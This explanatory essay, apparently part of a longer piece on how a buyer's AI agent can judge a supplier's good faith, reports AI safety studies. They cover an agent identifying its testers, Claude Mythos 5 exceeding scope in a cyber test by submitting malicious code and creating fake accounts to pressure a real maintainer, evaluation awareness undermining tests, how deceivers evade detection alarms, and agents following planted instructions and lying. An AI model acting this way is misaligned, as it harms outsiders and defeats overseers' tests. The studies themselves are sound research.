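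Removing the cues is difficult when the whole setting is artificial. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on an agent called OpenClaw, which it had confined to a closed environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of UK AISI's research.

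A buyer has an easier job because it can turn its real orders into tests. If it tosses a coin after each crate arrives to decide whether to count the contents, the supplier can't have known when packing the crate whether it would be counted, so the counted crates are a fair sample of all the crates. But the counts don't show how the supplier would behave under an exclusive contract or after a large prepayment, which the buyer has never tried. A supplier that knows about the coin may also behave well only while the buyer keeps tossing it.

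### Replaying a scenario with one belief changed

An agent that fails a test may have misunderstood the situation, just as the supplier that shipped to a closed factory may have had an old address. UK AISI tried the same remedy for this after one of its own tests went wrong. It corrected the information and watched what the agent did next.

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could break into computer networks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*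 (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the examiners had invented them. In its August report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the institute said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real. This matters for intent, because an agent that believes its target is fictional does not mean to hurt anyone.

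Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the run with different information. On long tasks, a summary replaces earlier work that is too long for the model to keep in full. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet.

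They used each version in two ways. In one, Mythos 5 carried on with the task for up to 50 turns while another program invented the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the outside world. In the other, they asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits in place, it still continued the attack or prepared for one in all 25 runs. The number dropped to 3 in 25 only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

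If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, telling it the maintainer was real should have stopped it. So a simple mistake about the target is a poor explanation for the attack.

Malice may not explain Mythos 5's behaviour well. The model was trying to get the protected data, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its motive was probably to complete the task, though they found this hard to analyse. If so, harm to the maintainer could have been a side effect that it disregarded, which the counterfactual definition of intent distinguishes from an aim. An explicit ban also had a large effect, which fits a model that gives too little weight to harm better than one that seeks it.

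The researchers could edit what Mythos 5 read but not what it believed. The replays were simulations, so a model that saw through them would have been right to think that nobody could get hurt. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, suspected a simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the main results. Mythos 5's answers suggest that it had taken in the edits, but it gave those answers only when asked and may not have considered the matter while working. Among the models other than GPT-6 Astra, including Mythos 5, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about real harm, depending on the model.

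The result also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in this comparison said it would under conditions where they frequently attacked. Only three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

The replays also showed how Mythos 5 reached its convenient belief that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, all of which supported that belief. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a trap set by the examiners, although many human programmers keep such files. Less capable Anthropic models used the invalid arguments less, so lack of ability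 doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning.

For a buyer, such a pattern resembles billing errors that always favour the supplier. Each mistake may be sincere in some sense, but a party whose mistakes depend on what it wants will keep making them after corrections. A buyer can come closest to such a replay by placing two orders that differ in only one fact, although the agent may remember the first when it receives the second.

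### Passing for different reasons

To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where they could attack an outsider to complete a task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning for not going through with the attack when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
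|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both got perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. This difference was visible only in the models' written reasoning. A buyer's agent can't read its supplier's reasoning, but it can at least make cheating easy in its tests, so that the supplier doesn't pass just because it had no chance to cheat.

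### Suspicion and changed conduct

The newer Anthropic models in the table did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Even the rate of recognition depends on how one measures it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted a thought that hadn't influenced the run, or the model may have suspected a test during the run without writing that down.

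An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it thinks somebody is judging its character, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when it was not. They note that OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its models' internal working traffic, where the work was real. If a supplier's agent steals and then says it thought the order was a test, it might make the same mistake with a real order.

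UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a much higher rate of suspicion for a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect. They use tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. It also criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so the difference between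 them is meaningless.

The distinction matters a lot in the detection formula, where r should count only recognition that prevents misconduct. Suppose a supplier suspects each test independently with probability 96%, and would otherwise cheat in one test out of ten.

| Share of suspected tests in which suspicion prevents cheating | Effective r | Chance of catching the cheat in 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
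| None | 0 | 99% |
| Half | 0.48 | 93% |
| All | 0.96 | 18% |

A buyer could estimate how much a supplier's conduct depends on expecting a count by announcing a count on some randomly chosen orders and secretly counting the others as well. If the crates are fuller in the announced orders, the supplier packs more when it expects a count. If they are equally full, the supplier may be honest, or it may have guessed that the buyer counts every order.

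## Noticing deception without a model of the deceiver, and the cost of false suspicion

The buyer's agent can only design tests for the kinds of cheating it can imagine from a bad-faith supplier. Bayes' rule has the same weakness, because an agent whose list of possible types omits the real one can update correctly and still become almost certain of a wrong one.

Suppose the list contains the two familiar types, a good-faith supplier that is late with probability 0.3 and a bad-faith one that is late with probability 0.6. The next twenty deliveries all arrive on time. Each one multiplies the odds of good faith by 1.75, so the buyer's belief in good faith rises from 0.80 to above 0.99999. Yet the good-faith supplier on the list would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of making twenty on-time deliveries in a row. Neither type explains the record well, but the buyer is now almost certain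 of the one that explains it better. The real supplier may be unusually well run, or it may be taking special care until it receives a large prepaid order.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, test a hypothesis about another agent's behaviour on its own instead of ranking it against others. At each step, the receiver records the agent's action and draws a random action from the probabilities given by the hypothesis. It then scores how well each of the two sequences fits those probabilities. By drawing many more sequences, it learns how much such scores differ by chance, and it rejects the hypothesis if the real sequence's score differs by too much, using a significance level of 0.01. A receiver that keeps rejecting its hypothesis can build a new one or fall back on *maximin*, the choice whose worst outcome is least bad.

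In simulations with agents that ignored each other's actions, the test's accuracy was often close to 100%. It was less accurate with agents that reacted to each other. It still usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it failed to reject many wrong ones because the receiver's own actions never prompted behaviour that would have exposed them. Detection improved considerably when the receiver acted at random. Similarly, a buyer that never complains can't find out whether it is wrong about how its supplier handles complaints.

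### A generous opening and a run of low offers

A counterparty that knows which types the receiver considers possible can choose which wrong type to resemble. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. Each side keeps its share if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

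The receiver's list contains three simple senders. One picks at random from 11 equally likely offers. The other two each have a limit, with one wanting to keep at least 0.1 of each unit and the other at least 0.5. They open with an offer near zero and raise it after a refusal until they reach their limit. The receiver should refuse low offers from a sender with a limit, since this brings better ones, but accept any offer from the random sender, since refusing doesn't affect its later offers.

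The deceiver also has a limit, but it can predict what the receiver will infer. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the simple senders with limits would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver accepts them. A deceiver with a limit of 0.1 keeps 40% more on average than the receiver expects, and one with a limit of 0.5 keeps 70% more. The receiver mistakes both for random senders in all twelve rounds.

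Suppose a deceiver offers 0.4 once and then 0.1 eleven times. A random sender would produce exactly this sequence with probability (1/11)¹², the same as any other sequence of twelve offers, so low offers look no less likely from a random sender than high ones. Updating on the three types therefore misses how unusual the run of low offers is. A random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.1 or less only about once in 140 million times, which should alarm the receiver.

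Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets four conditions. It earns the deceiver at least as much reward as any other policy, it makes a wrong type seem at least as likely as the true one, it leads the victim to act against its own interest, and the victim can't reason deeply enough to see through it. This definition is broad. They say it covers a receiver that refuses offers to get better ones from a simple sender, which many people would call hard bargaining.

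### Checking the record against the believed type

The receiver can't work out what the deceiver is planning, but it can notice that its partner's actions and its own earnings differ from what it would see with a random sender. An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), sets out a defence based on this. In every round, the receiver simulates what each type on its list would have done, then compares the simulations with its partner's real actions and its own earnings.

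If a type's actions don't depend on what happened before, the receiver can compare how often each action occurs with how often it should:

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency.

With δ = 0.5, a supplier that should be late 30% of the time passes if it is late between 15% and 45% of the time. But after two deliveries, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so every supplier would fail. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change with the length of the record.

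For types that react to earlier events, the receiver simulates many sequences that the type might produce, compresses each one with gzip, a common file-compression program, and records how much it shrinks. The real sequence passes if its compression lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones (the 10th and 90th when δ = 0.1). Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so this check can catch a sender that keeps making the same low offer.

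Similarly, for the earnings check, the receiver's total so far must lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of its totals in the simulations.

The receiver permanently drops any type that fails either check. Once it has dropped them all, it switches to a protective policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, so neither side earns anything more. A deceiver that foresees this has a reason not to trigger the policy.

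### Results in the two games

With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and pay the receiver enough to pass the check on earnings. Eventually they repeated themselves too often and set off the alarm.

The defence mainly made the outcome more equal, sometimes by leaving both sides with less, so a lower ratio doesn't mean that the receiver earned more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of δ and ω, and none worked best against every sender. Against the deceiver with a limit of 0.1, some combinations left the receiver about as well off as without the defence, while others cut its earnings by more than half. The deceiver with a limit of 0.5 took part only when the settings were loose, because stricter ones would have forced it to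 offer more than it was willing to.

The second game is zero-sum, so one player wins whatever the other loses. One of two payoff tables, chosen at random, applies for all twelve rounds. The row player knows which table it is, while the column player has to infer it from the row player's choices. Neither learns its winnings until the end. The figures below are the row player's winnings in a round.

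| Table and row | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies. A simple row player chooses the top row, which earns 2 on average if the column player picks at random, compared with 0.67 for the bottom row. The column player infers that table 1 applies, chooses the middle column and loses nothing. A deceptive row player instead opens with the bottom row, as though table 2 applied. The column player then moves to the left column and loses 4 a round. On average, the deceiver won 7 points a round more than its victim.

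A column player that reasons more deeply recognises the trick, chooses the right-hand column and wins 2 whenever the deceiver plays the bottom row. In this match, Alon and colleagues gave the defence to the deceiver. The players can't see their winnings, so the deceiver could check only its opponent's actions. It expected the left column, so repeated choices of the right-hand column triggered the defence. The deceiver then switched to the row whose worst outcome was least bad, which in table 1 is the top row, the one a simple player would choose. The column player responded with the middle column, and both earned zero.

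This shows that the defence can work without any information about earnings. But the player it protected from a cleverer opponent was itself a would-be deceiver. The naive column player, which had lost heavily, did not have the defence.

### What a deceiver can still take

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works, so it can simulate the alarm and stop just short of setting it off. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

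The alarm can still limit the damage because a deceiver gains only by behaving differently from the type it imitates. If it behaved exactly like a random sender, the receiver would lose nothing by treating it as one. A receiver that tolerates only small departures from that behaviour therefore limits how much the deceiver can gain.

We can calculate the size of this effect for the ultimatum game. Random offers average 0.5, so a receiver that accepts all twelve expects to earn 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Suppose the receiver checks its total once, at the end, and objects only if the total is too low.

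| Lowest total that passes | That total | Most a deceiver can hold back | Truly random senders that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | 5.4 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 10th percentile | 4.6 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 1st percentile | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1% |

Without any check, the deceiver that offers 0.4 once and 0.1 eleven times holds back 4.5. The loosest limit in the table cuts this amount by nearly half. The strictest limit cuts it to almost zero but wrongly rejects three in ten sincere senders.

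The simulated defence was harsher, because it also flagged high totals and repeated its checks in every round. With ω = 0.3, an opening offer looks random only if it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which excludes 6 of the 11 possible offers. Under strict settings, the receiver earned very little from truly random senders. A deceiver can adjust its offers to look more typical, but a random sender doesn't, so it keeps failing the checks.

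The check on earnings only works if the receiver knows what it has earned, so it would miss the slightly inferior steel. It also raises the alarm only after the loss, so it can't stop a supplier that is waiting to cheat on one large prepaid order.

Mathematical guarantees for such alarms tend to concern the long run. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an attacker that comes between a learning agent and its environment. It proves that a detector that monitors departures from expected value will catch the attack with few false alarms, even if the attack begins late. This guarantee requires the defender to have a certain information advantage over the attacker, and it holds only as the observation time grows without limit, so a buyer that places twelve orders a year can't rely on it.

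The buyer can make evasion harder by keeping its limits secret. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trains detectors to recognise accounts in influence campaigns that adapt to avoid detection. These accounts can tell whether the detector is still monitoring them, but not its threshold for flagging them. The detector can flag an account, pass it or wait for more posts, and its training penalises both false alarms and delay.

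### How many of the accused are guilty

Suppose that 2% of suppliers act in bad faith, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 10% of the honest ones. For 1,000 suppliers, the numbers are:

| | Bad faith | Good faith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged suppliers, or about 16%, are acting in bad faith. A bad-faith supplier is nine times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, but honest suppliers outnumber bad-faith ones by 49 to 1.

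A flag therefore lowers the buyer's belief that a supplier is honest from 0.98 to 0.84, still above the trust threshold of 0.75. With a gain of 1 from each honest supplier and a loss of 3 from each dishonest one, a buyer that refuses all 116 flagged suppliers avoids losing 54 but gives up 98, so it would do better to ignore the detector. Refusing flagged suppliers is worthwhile only if the detector flags fewer than about 5.5% of honest ones.

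The same detector is far more useful where bad faith is common. If 20% of suppliers acted in bad faith, 69% of those it flagged would be acting in bad faith, and the buyer should refuse them. The buyer therefore needs to estimate how common bad faith is before interpreting a flag.

Repeated checks can easily produce a false-alarm rate of 10%, even when each check is rarely wrong. If a buyer checks each supplier once a month and wrongly flags an honest one 1% of the time, it will flag about 11% of honest suppliers at least once within a year, assuming the checks are independent.

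Evasion also makes the flags less reliable. Suppose bad-faith suppliers learn roughly where the limits are, and the detector now catches only 45% of them. It still flags 98 honest suppliers, who don't know there is anything to avoid, but only 9 bad-faith ones. The share of flagged suppliers who are acting in bad faith falls to about 8%.

A second flag based on unrelated evidence would matter much more than the first. If it had the same error rates, it would lower the buyer's belief in the supplier's good faith to 0.38, and the buyer should stop ordering. But if the supplier has simply changed its warehouse software, rerunning the same check will probably produce the same false alarm.

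An alarm also doesn't show which way the receiver's model is wrong. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) treats an alarm as a sign that the agent has misjudged how the other party reasons. In the ultimatum game, a partner who is cleverer, simpler or more generous than expected can trigger the defence. A receiver could ignore unexpectedly high earnings, but partners sometimes use generosity as bait.

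### Reading strategy into simple behaviour

A receiver might try to avoid being fooled by assuming from the start that its partner is deceptive. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) tests this in the same twelve-round game. It compares two receivers. The suspicious one believes that every sender is either the deceiver or truly random. The other, which the deceiver fools, expects only simple senders.

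| Actual sender | Receiver that expects simple senders | Suspicious receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | Takes it for random and accepts low offers | Sees through it and refuses low offers |
| Truly random | Recognises it after about 2 rounds | Recognises it after about 5 rounds |
| Simple, with a limit | Refuses low offers until they improve | Takes it for random and accepts low offers |

Suspicion helps the receiver when the sender really is a deceiver. By refusing low offers, the receiver makes itself look more demanding than it is, and a deceiver with a limit of 0.5 then offers more. The receiver still earns less than the sender, but the gap narrows.

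The suspicious receiver needs more evidence when the sender is random, because a deceiver could be imitating a random sender. The delay does the receiver little harm, since accepting most offers is the right response anyway.

The suspicious receiver's serious loss comes against the simplest strategic sender, which opens by offering nothing. A deceiver would open with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4 to look random, so the receiver takes this sender for a random one, the only other type it considers. It concludes that it can't influence the offers and accepts most of them. But this sender raises its offers only after a refusal, so they stay low. A receiver that expected a simple sender could have pushed them up to 0.5.

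Like the receiver that the deceiver exploited, the suspicious receiver has too narrow a list. It never discovers its mistake because it never refuses, and only a refusal would show that the sender responds to refusals. Similarly, a supplier's pricing agent might quote a high price and lower it whenever a customer objects. A buyer's agent that expects only elaborate tricks might not recognise this and would keep paying the full price.

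Random-looking behaviour aroused suspicion only when the receiver thought it was deliberate. In the main simulations, agents almost always took the action they considered best, so an odd offer looked like part of a plan. When Alon and colleagues ran a version in which agents made many more errors, the suspicious receiver took a random sender for a harmless one that often made mistakes.

They suggest that this kind of overinterpretation may help to explain paranoia. The evidence so far comes from simulated agents, and they propose experiments in which people play against computer partners of varying sophistication. They predict that people with persecutory delusions will do as well as others against a deceptive partner but read too much into the behaviour of simple ones.

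Keeping both simple and sophisticated types on the list is one remedy, though it takes more computation. An anomaly check could also show that the list is wrong, but the protective policy described above would work poorly against a simple sender, because it would mean refusing the improved offers too.

The receiver would lose less by refusing a few offers to tell a random sender from a simple sender with a limit, since each refusal loses it only the small amount it turned down. After the receiver refuses an offer of 0.1, a random sender's next offer will be higher 9 times out of 11, so one improvement proves little. But a random sender will soon go below an offer that the receiver has already refused, which a simple sender with a limit never does. A buyer's agent can do much the same by objecting to a few quotes and seeing whether the price comes down and stays down.

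## How well language-model agents judge their counterparties

A buyer's agent built on a language model will seldom do the calculations described so far unless somebody programs it to. It is more likely to read the record of past dealings and form an opinion of the seller, which may or may not affect its next offer. Researchers have started to measure how agents form these opinions and whether they act on them, often by letting agents negotiate while at least one has something to hide.

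### Twenty negotiations with a saboteur

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate the terms of twenty city projects in a row, such as permits for small freight depots. The agents represented a delivery company, a transport department, a neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board.

Each project had five open issues with four options each. The agents took turns proposing a package of one option per issue, and the others voted on it. A package passed if at least four of the five parties accepted it, counting the proposer, and the talks failed if no package passed within 15 rounds. Every agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total below which it preferred no deal. In the main setting, 8 to 10 of the 1,024 possible packages met the minimums of all four honest parties.

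The aviation board's agent was the saboteur. Its prompt gave it plausible public priorities but set its minimum acceptable score above the highest possible score, so it gained whenever the talks failed. The prompt also included a warning that an obvious blocker loses influence. Two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum, and the other two were more willing to settle. A second setting had only one hard bargainer. The honest agents therefore faced the same difficulty as the labour board in the hospital case, because a refusal could come from a party that wanted better terms or from one that wanted no agreement.

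After each game, every agent read the public transcript and updated a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other agents. It carried only these scores into the next negotiation.

### Three ways of scoring trust

All scores began at 0.5. In the *free-form* method, the agent chose its own criteria and gave each counterpart a mark for the latest game. The new score was 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the mark.

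The *rubric* method averaged marks in the same way but based them on five measures:

- how often the party's rejection helped to sink a proposal that failed by one vote
- how much support its own proposals received
- how often it rejected packages that most of the others accepted
- how often its own proposals failed by one vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The agent decided how much weight to give each measure.

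The third method adapts the *beta reputation system*, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. The language model only counts events, and ordinary code computes the score. For example, a party earns a positive count by accepting an offer that meets its stated conditions, and a negative count by demanding an option and then rejecting it without explanation when someone offers it. Firmness and refusals alone don't count against a party.

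Let P and N be the positive and negative counts from the latest game, and let G and B be running totals of good and bad evidence, which start at zero. The code updates them as

G ← 0.9 G + P/(P + N),
B ← 0.9 B + N/(P + N),

and then computes

trust = (G + 1)/(G + B + 2).

If the agent reports no events, the code only shrinks the old totals. A party with three positive counts and one negative in its first game gets G = 0.75 and B = 0.25, so its trust is 1.75/3, or 0.58. Each game adds at most one unit of evidence, however many events it contains. Because old evidence fades by a tenth per game, the total stays below 10, which keeps trust between 1/12 and 11/12. The name comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. The last formula gives the distribution's mean.

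### Finding the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues count a detection when an honest agent trusts the saboteur less than every other counterpart. A random ranking of the four counterparts would do this a quarter of the time. The researchers focus on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both older than the leading models of late 2026. The other models they tested either reached agreement almost every time without any trust scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum.

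By the fifth game of the main setting, detection rates were between 82.5% and 100%, depending on the model and the method. Over the whole series, Gemini did best with free-form scoring (about 98%, compared with 74% to 77% with the rubric), while Grok did best with the rubric (95% to 97%, compared with 75% to 89% with free-form scoring). The beta system came second for both, at 89.5% to 95.4%, which makes it the safer choice when it isn't known which method suits a model.

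With the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. When its agents voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, the proposer was usually an honest hard bargainer and was the saboteur less than a third of the time. Several of the rubric's measures count rejections, and hard bargainers also reject many proposals.

Some agents also made the opposite mistake. When Grok agents scored freely and had advice on using the scores, hard bargainers gave the saboteur 0.56 on average, while agents readier to settle gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often described the saboteur's steady rejections as predictable and reliable. Agents that chose their own criteria put about three quarters of the weight on consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% on obstruction, so a party that always refused could still earn credit for consistency.

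Detection also depended on which model the saboteur ran on. Under free-form scoring with advice, honest agents detected a saboteur running on Gemini in 96.6% to 98.8% of assessments, and one running on Grok in 89.2% to 96.0%. A buyer that has tested its agent against one model's deceptions therefore can't assume the agent will detect another model's as often.

### Detecting the saboteur without acting on it

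The honest agents never needed the saboteur's vote, so one might expect them to reach more deals once they had identified the saboteur. The table shows how often groups of Grok agents reached agreement. "Advice" means instructions for interpreting the scores and using them when proposing and voting.

| What the honest agents had | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
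| Beta reputation scores | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| Beta reputation scores and advice | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores and advice | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, and advice | 36.5% | 49.0% |

Grok gained the most over having no scores, 23 points, with both beta and free-form scores. Gemini gained at most 16 points, although it had the most accurate free-form scores. Without advice on how to use the scores, no scoring method raised agreement by more than chance could explain. Advice with random scores also had no clear effect, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice.

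The scores that Grok agents formed without advice already contained most of the useful information. Sarker and colleagues gave these scores to agents that had advice, to test whether advice helped by improving the scores themselves. With one hard bargainer and beta scores, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, nearly as high as when the agents had advice throughout.

A package can pass with one rejection but not two. The saboteur usually rejected it, so the package failed if one honest hard bargainer also held out for better terms. In the main setting, this happened in around 90% of the failed games in which Gemini agents had trust scores. The agent that held out usually trusted the saboteur less than any other agent, but its private reasoning showed in only 0.8% of cases that it had noticed the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

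A buyer's agent may rate a supplier's trustworthiness at 0.3 and still pay in advance, unless its instructions tie the terms it offers to the rating. A trust threshold does this, provided the rating is a realistic estimate of the probability that the supplier will deal honestly.

An agent can reach a deal without judging the other side well. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a person. Some of the scripted counterparties bluffed about a final offer, invented a deadline or claimed a legal limit that didn't exist. In 48% of the deals they reached, the models broke at least one duty to the person they represented, for example by revealing the worst terms that person would accept. When the counterparty's message contained a planted instruction, the models followed it between 5% and 57% of the time.

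### A saboteur that waits

The saboteur in the twenty games gained from each failure and had no larger gain to wait for. Under its instructions, it would have lost out by letting the first ten projects succeed to earn trust. The detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would detect a supplier that behaves well until a large order comes. Sarker and colleagues call for tests with adversaries that adapt.

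Suppose a supplier earns only positive counts on ten orders and then only negative ones. The table uses the beta formula to show what might happen with the fading factor of 0.9 and with one of 0.5, which discounts older orders faster.

| Point in the relationship | Trust with factor 0.9 | Trust with factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After ten good orders | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| After one bad order | 0.77 | 0.50 |
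| After two bad orders | 0.68 | 0.37 |

With the slower factor, a buyer that treats the score as a probability and uses a threshold of 0.75 would order again after the first betrayal. The score would fall below 0.5 only after five bad orders. Each betrayal also counts as one unit of evidence, whether the order was a huge prepaid one or a box of screws.

Sarker and colleagues recalculated their scores with different factors and found the highest detection, 91.0%, at 0.9, compared with 86.5% at 0.5. But a higher factor gives the score a longer memory, which helps when a saboteur obstructs steadily. With a shorter memory, the score drops faster when a supplier starts behaving badly, but it also recovers faster. At a factor of 0.5, two good orders after a single bad one raise the score from 0.50 to 0.69.

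Another result suggests that earned trust would delay detection. When Grok agents scored freely, starting all scores at 0.9 instead of 0.1 lowered detection by 14 points. However, the saboteur had obstructed from the first game, so it had not earned its high starting score.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents also fail to use what they know about a counterparty's preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side's priorities were random and private. In some trials, one or both agents received a list that sorted the other's priorities into critical, important and flexible.

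An agent with a list of the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms that matter a lot to the other side and little to itself, and ask for something valuable in return. The agents' reasoning showed that they understood these priorities correctly and early. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. Informed agents moved their offers towards what the other side wanted without consistently gaining on their own priorities. The total value for the two sides rose slightly, from 1.10 when neither had a list to 1.15 when both did, on a scale where each side's ideal contract is worth 1.

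The final terms depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what the two sides valued. When agents had to write down what they would give and ask for before making each offer, their individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

Most of these trials used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models are from 2025. The lists were also in the prompt, so the accuracy of the agents' beliefs shows mainly that they could read and remember the lists. Working out a supplier's priorities from its offers is harder. A buyer's agent that manages it may still only become more accommodating, which would benefit a supplier acting in bad faith.

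### Secrecy that looks like deceit

Agents that lie don't always mean to exploit anyone. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office chat in which personal agents had to assign the employees they represented to two tasks. One of the two data scientists, Alice or Carol, had to work with Bob, but both had privately told friends that they refused to because he had harassed them. The agents were instructed to protect such confidences, and a colleague's agent kept asking them what the actual obstacle was.

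An agent could reveal the secret, give a misleading reason, accept the unwanted task, or refuse to explain, which kept the secret honestly but prolonged the deadlock. Across seven open-weight models, 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Although nobody had instructed them to deceive, 41 of these made false claims and 66 presented some other true consideration as the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither.

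A supplier's agent might likewise blame a delay on a broken machine because the true cause is another customer's confidential order. Suppose honest agents with a secret mislead as often as those in Taraz and colleagues' scenario did, in 107 of 135 cases, and dishonest agents always do. A buyer that discovers the false excuse should then lower its belief in the supplier's good faith only from 0.80 to 0.76, because the likelihood ratio is 0.79. This is an extreme case, because the scenario was designed to corner the agents, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that its rates apply elsewhere. If few honest suppliers have anything to hide, a false excuse is much stronger evidence of bad faith.

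The supplier's instructions also affect how honest its agent appears. The table gives percentages of all 140 agents at each level of instruction.

| Instruction about confidences | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 20% |
| Strong | 1% | 21% |

A buyer can't see these instructions, but it can choose how hard to press for reasons. In a comparison that left out two of the models, removing the pressure reduced the share of agents making false claims from 30% to 13%, while misdirection rose from 41% to 52%. A buyer's agent that accepts "I can't discuss that" may hear fewer outright falsehoods, but it will still need to check any explanations it gets.

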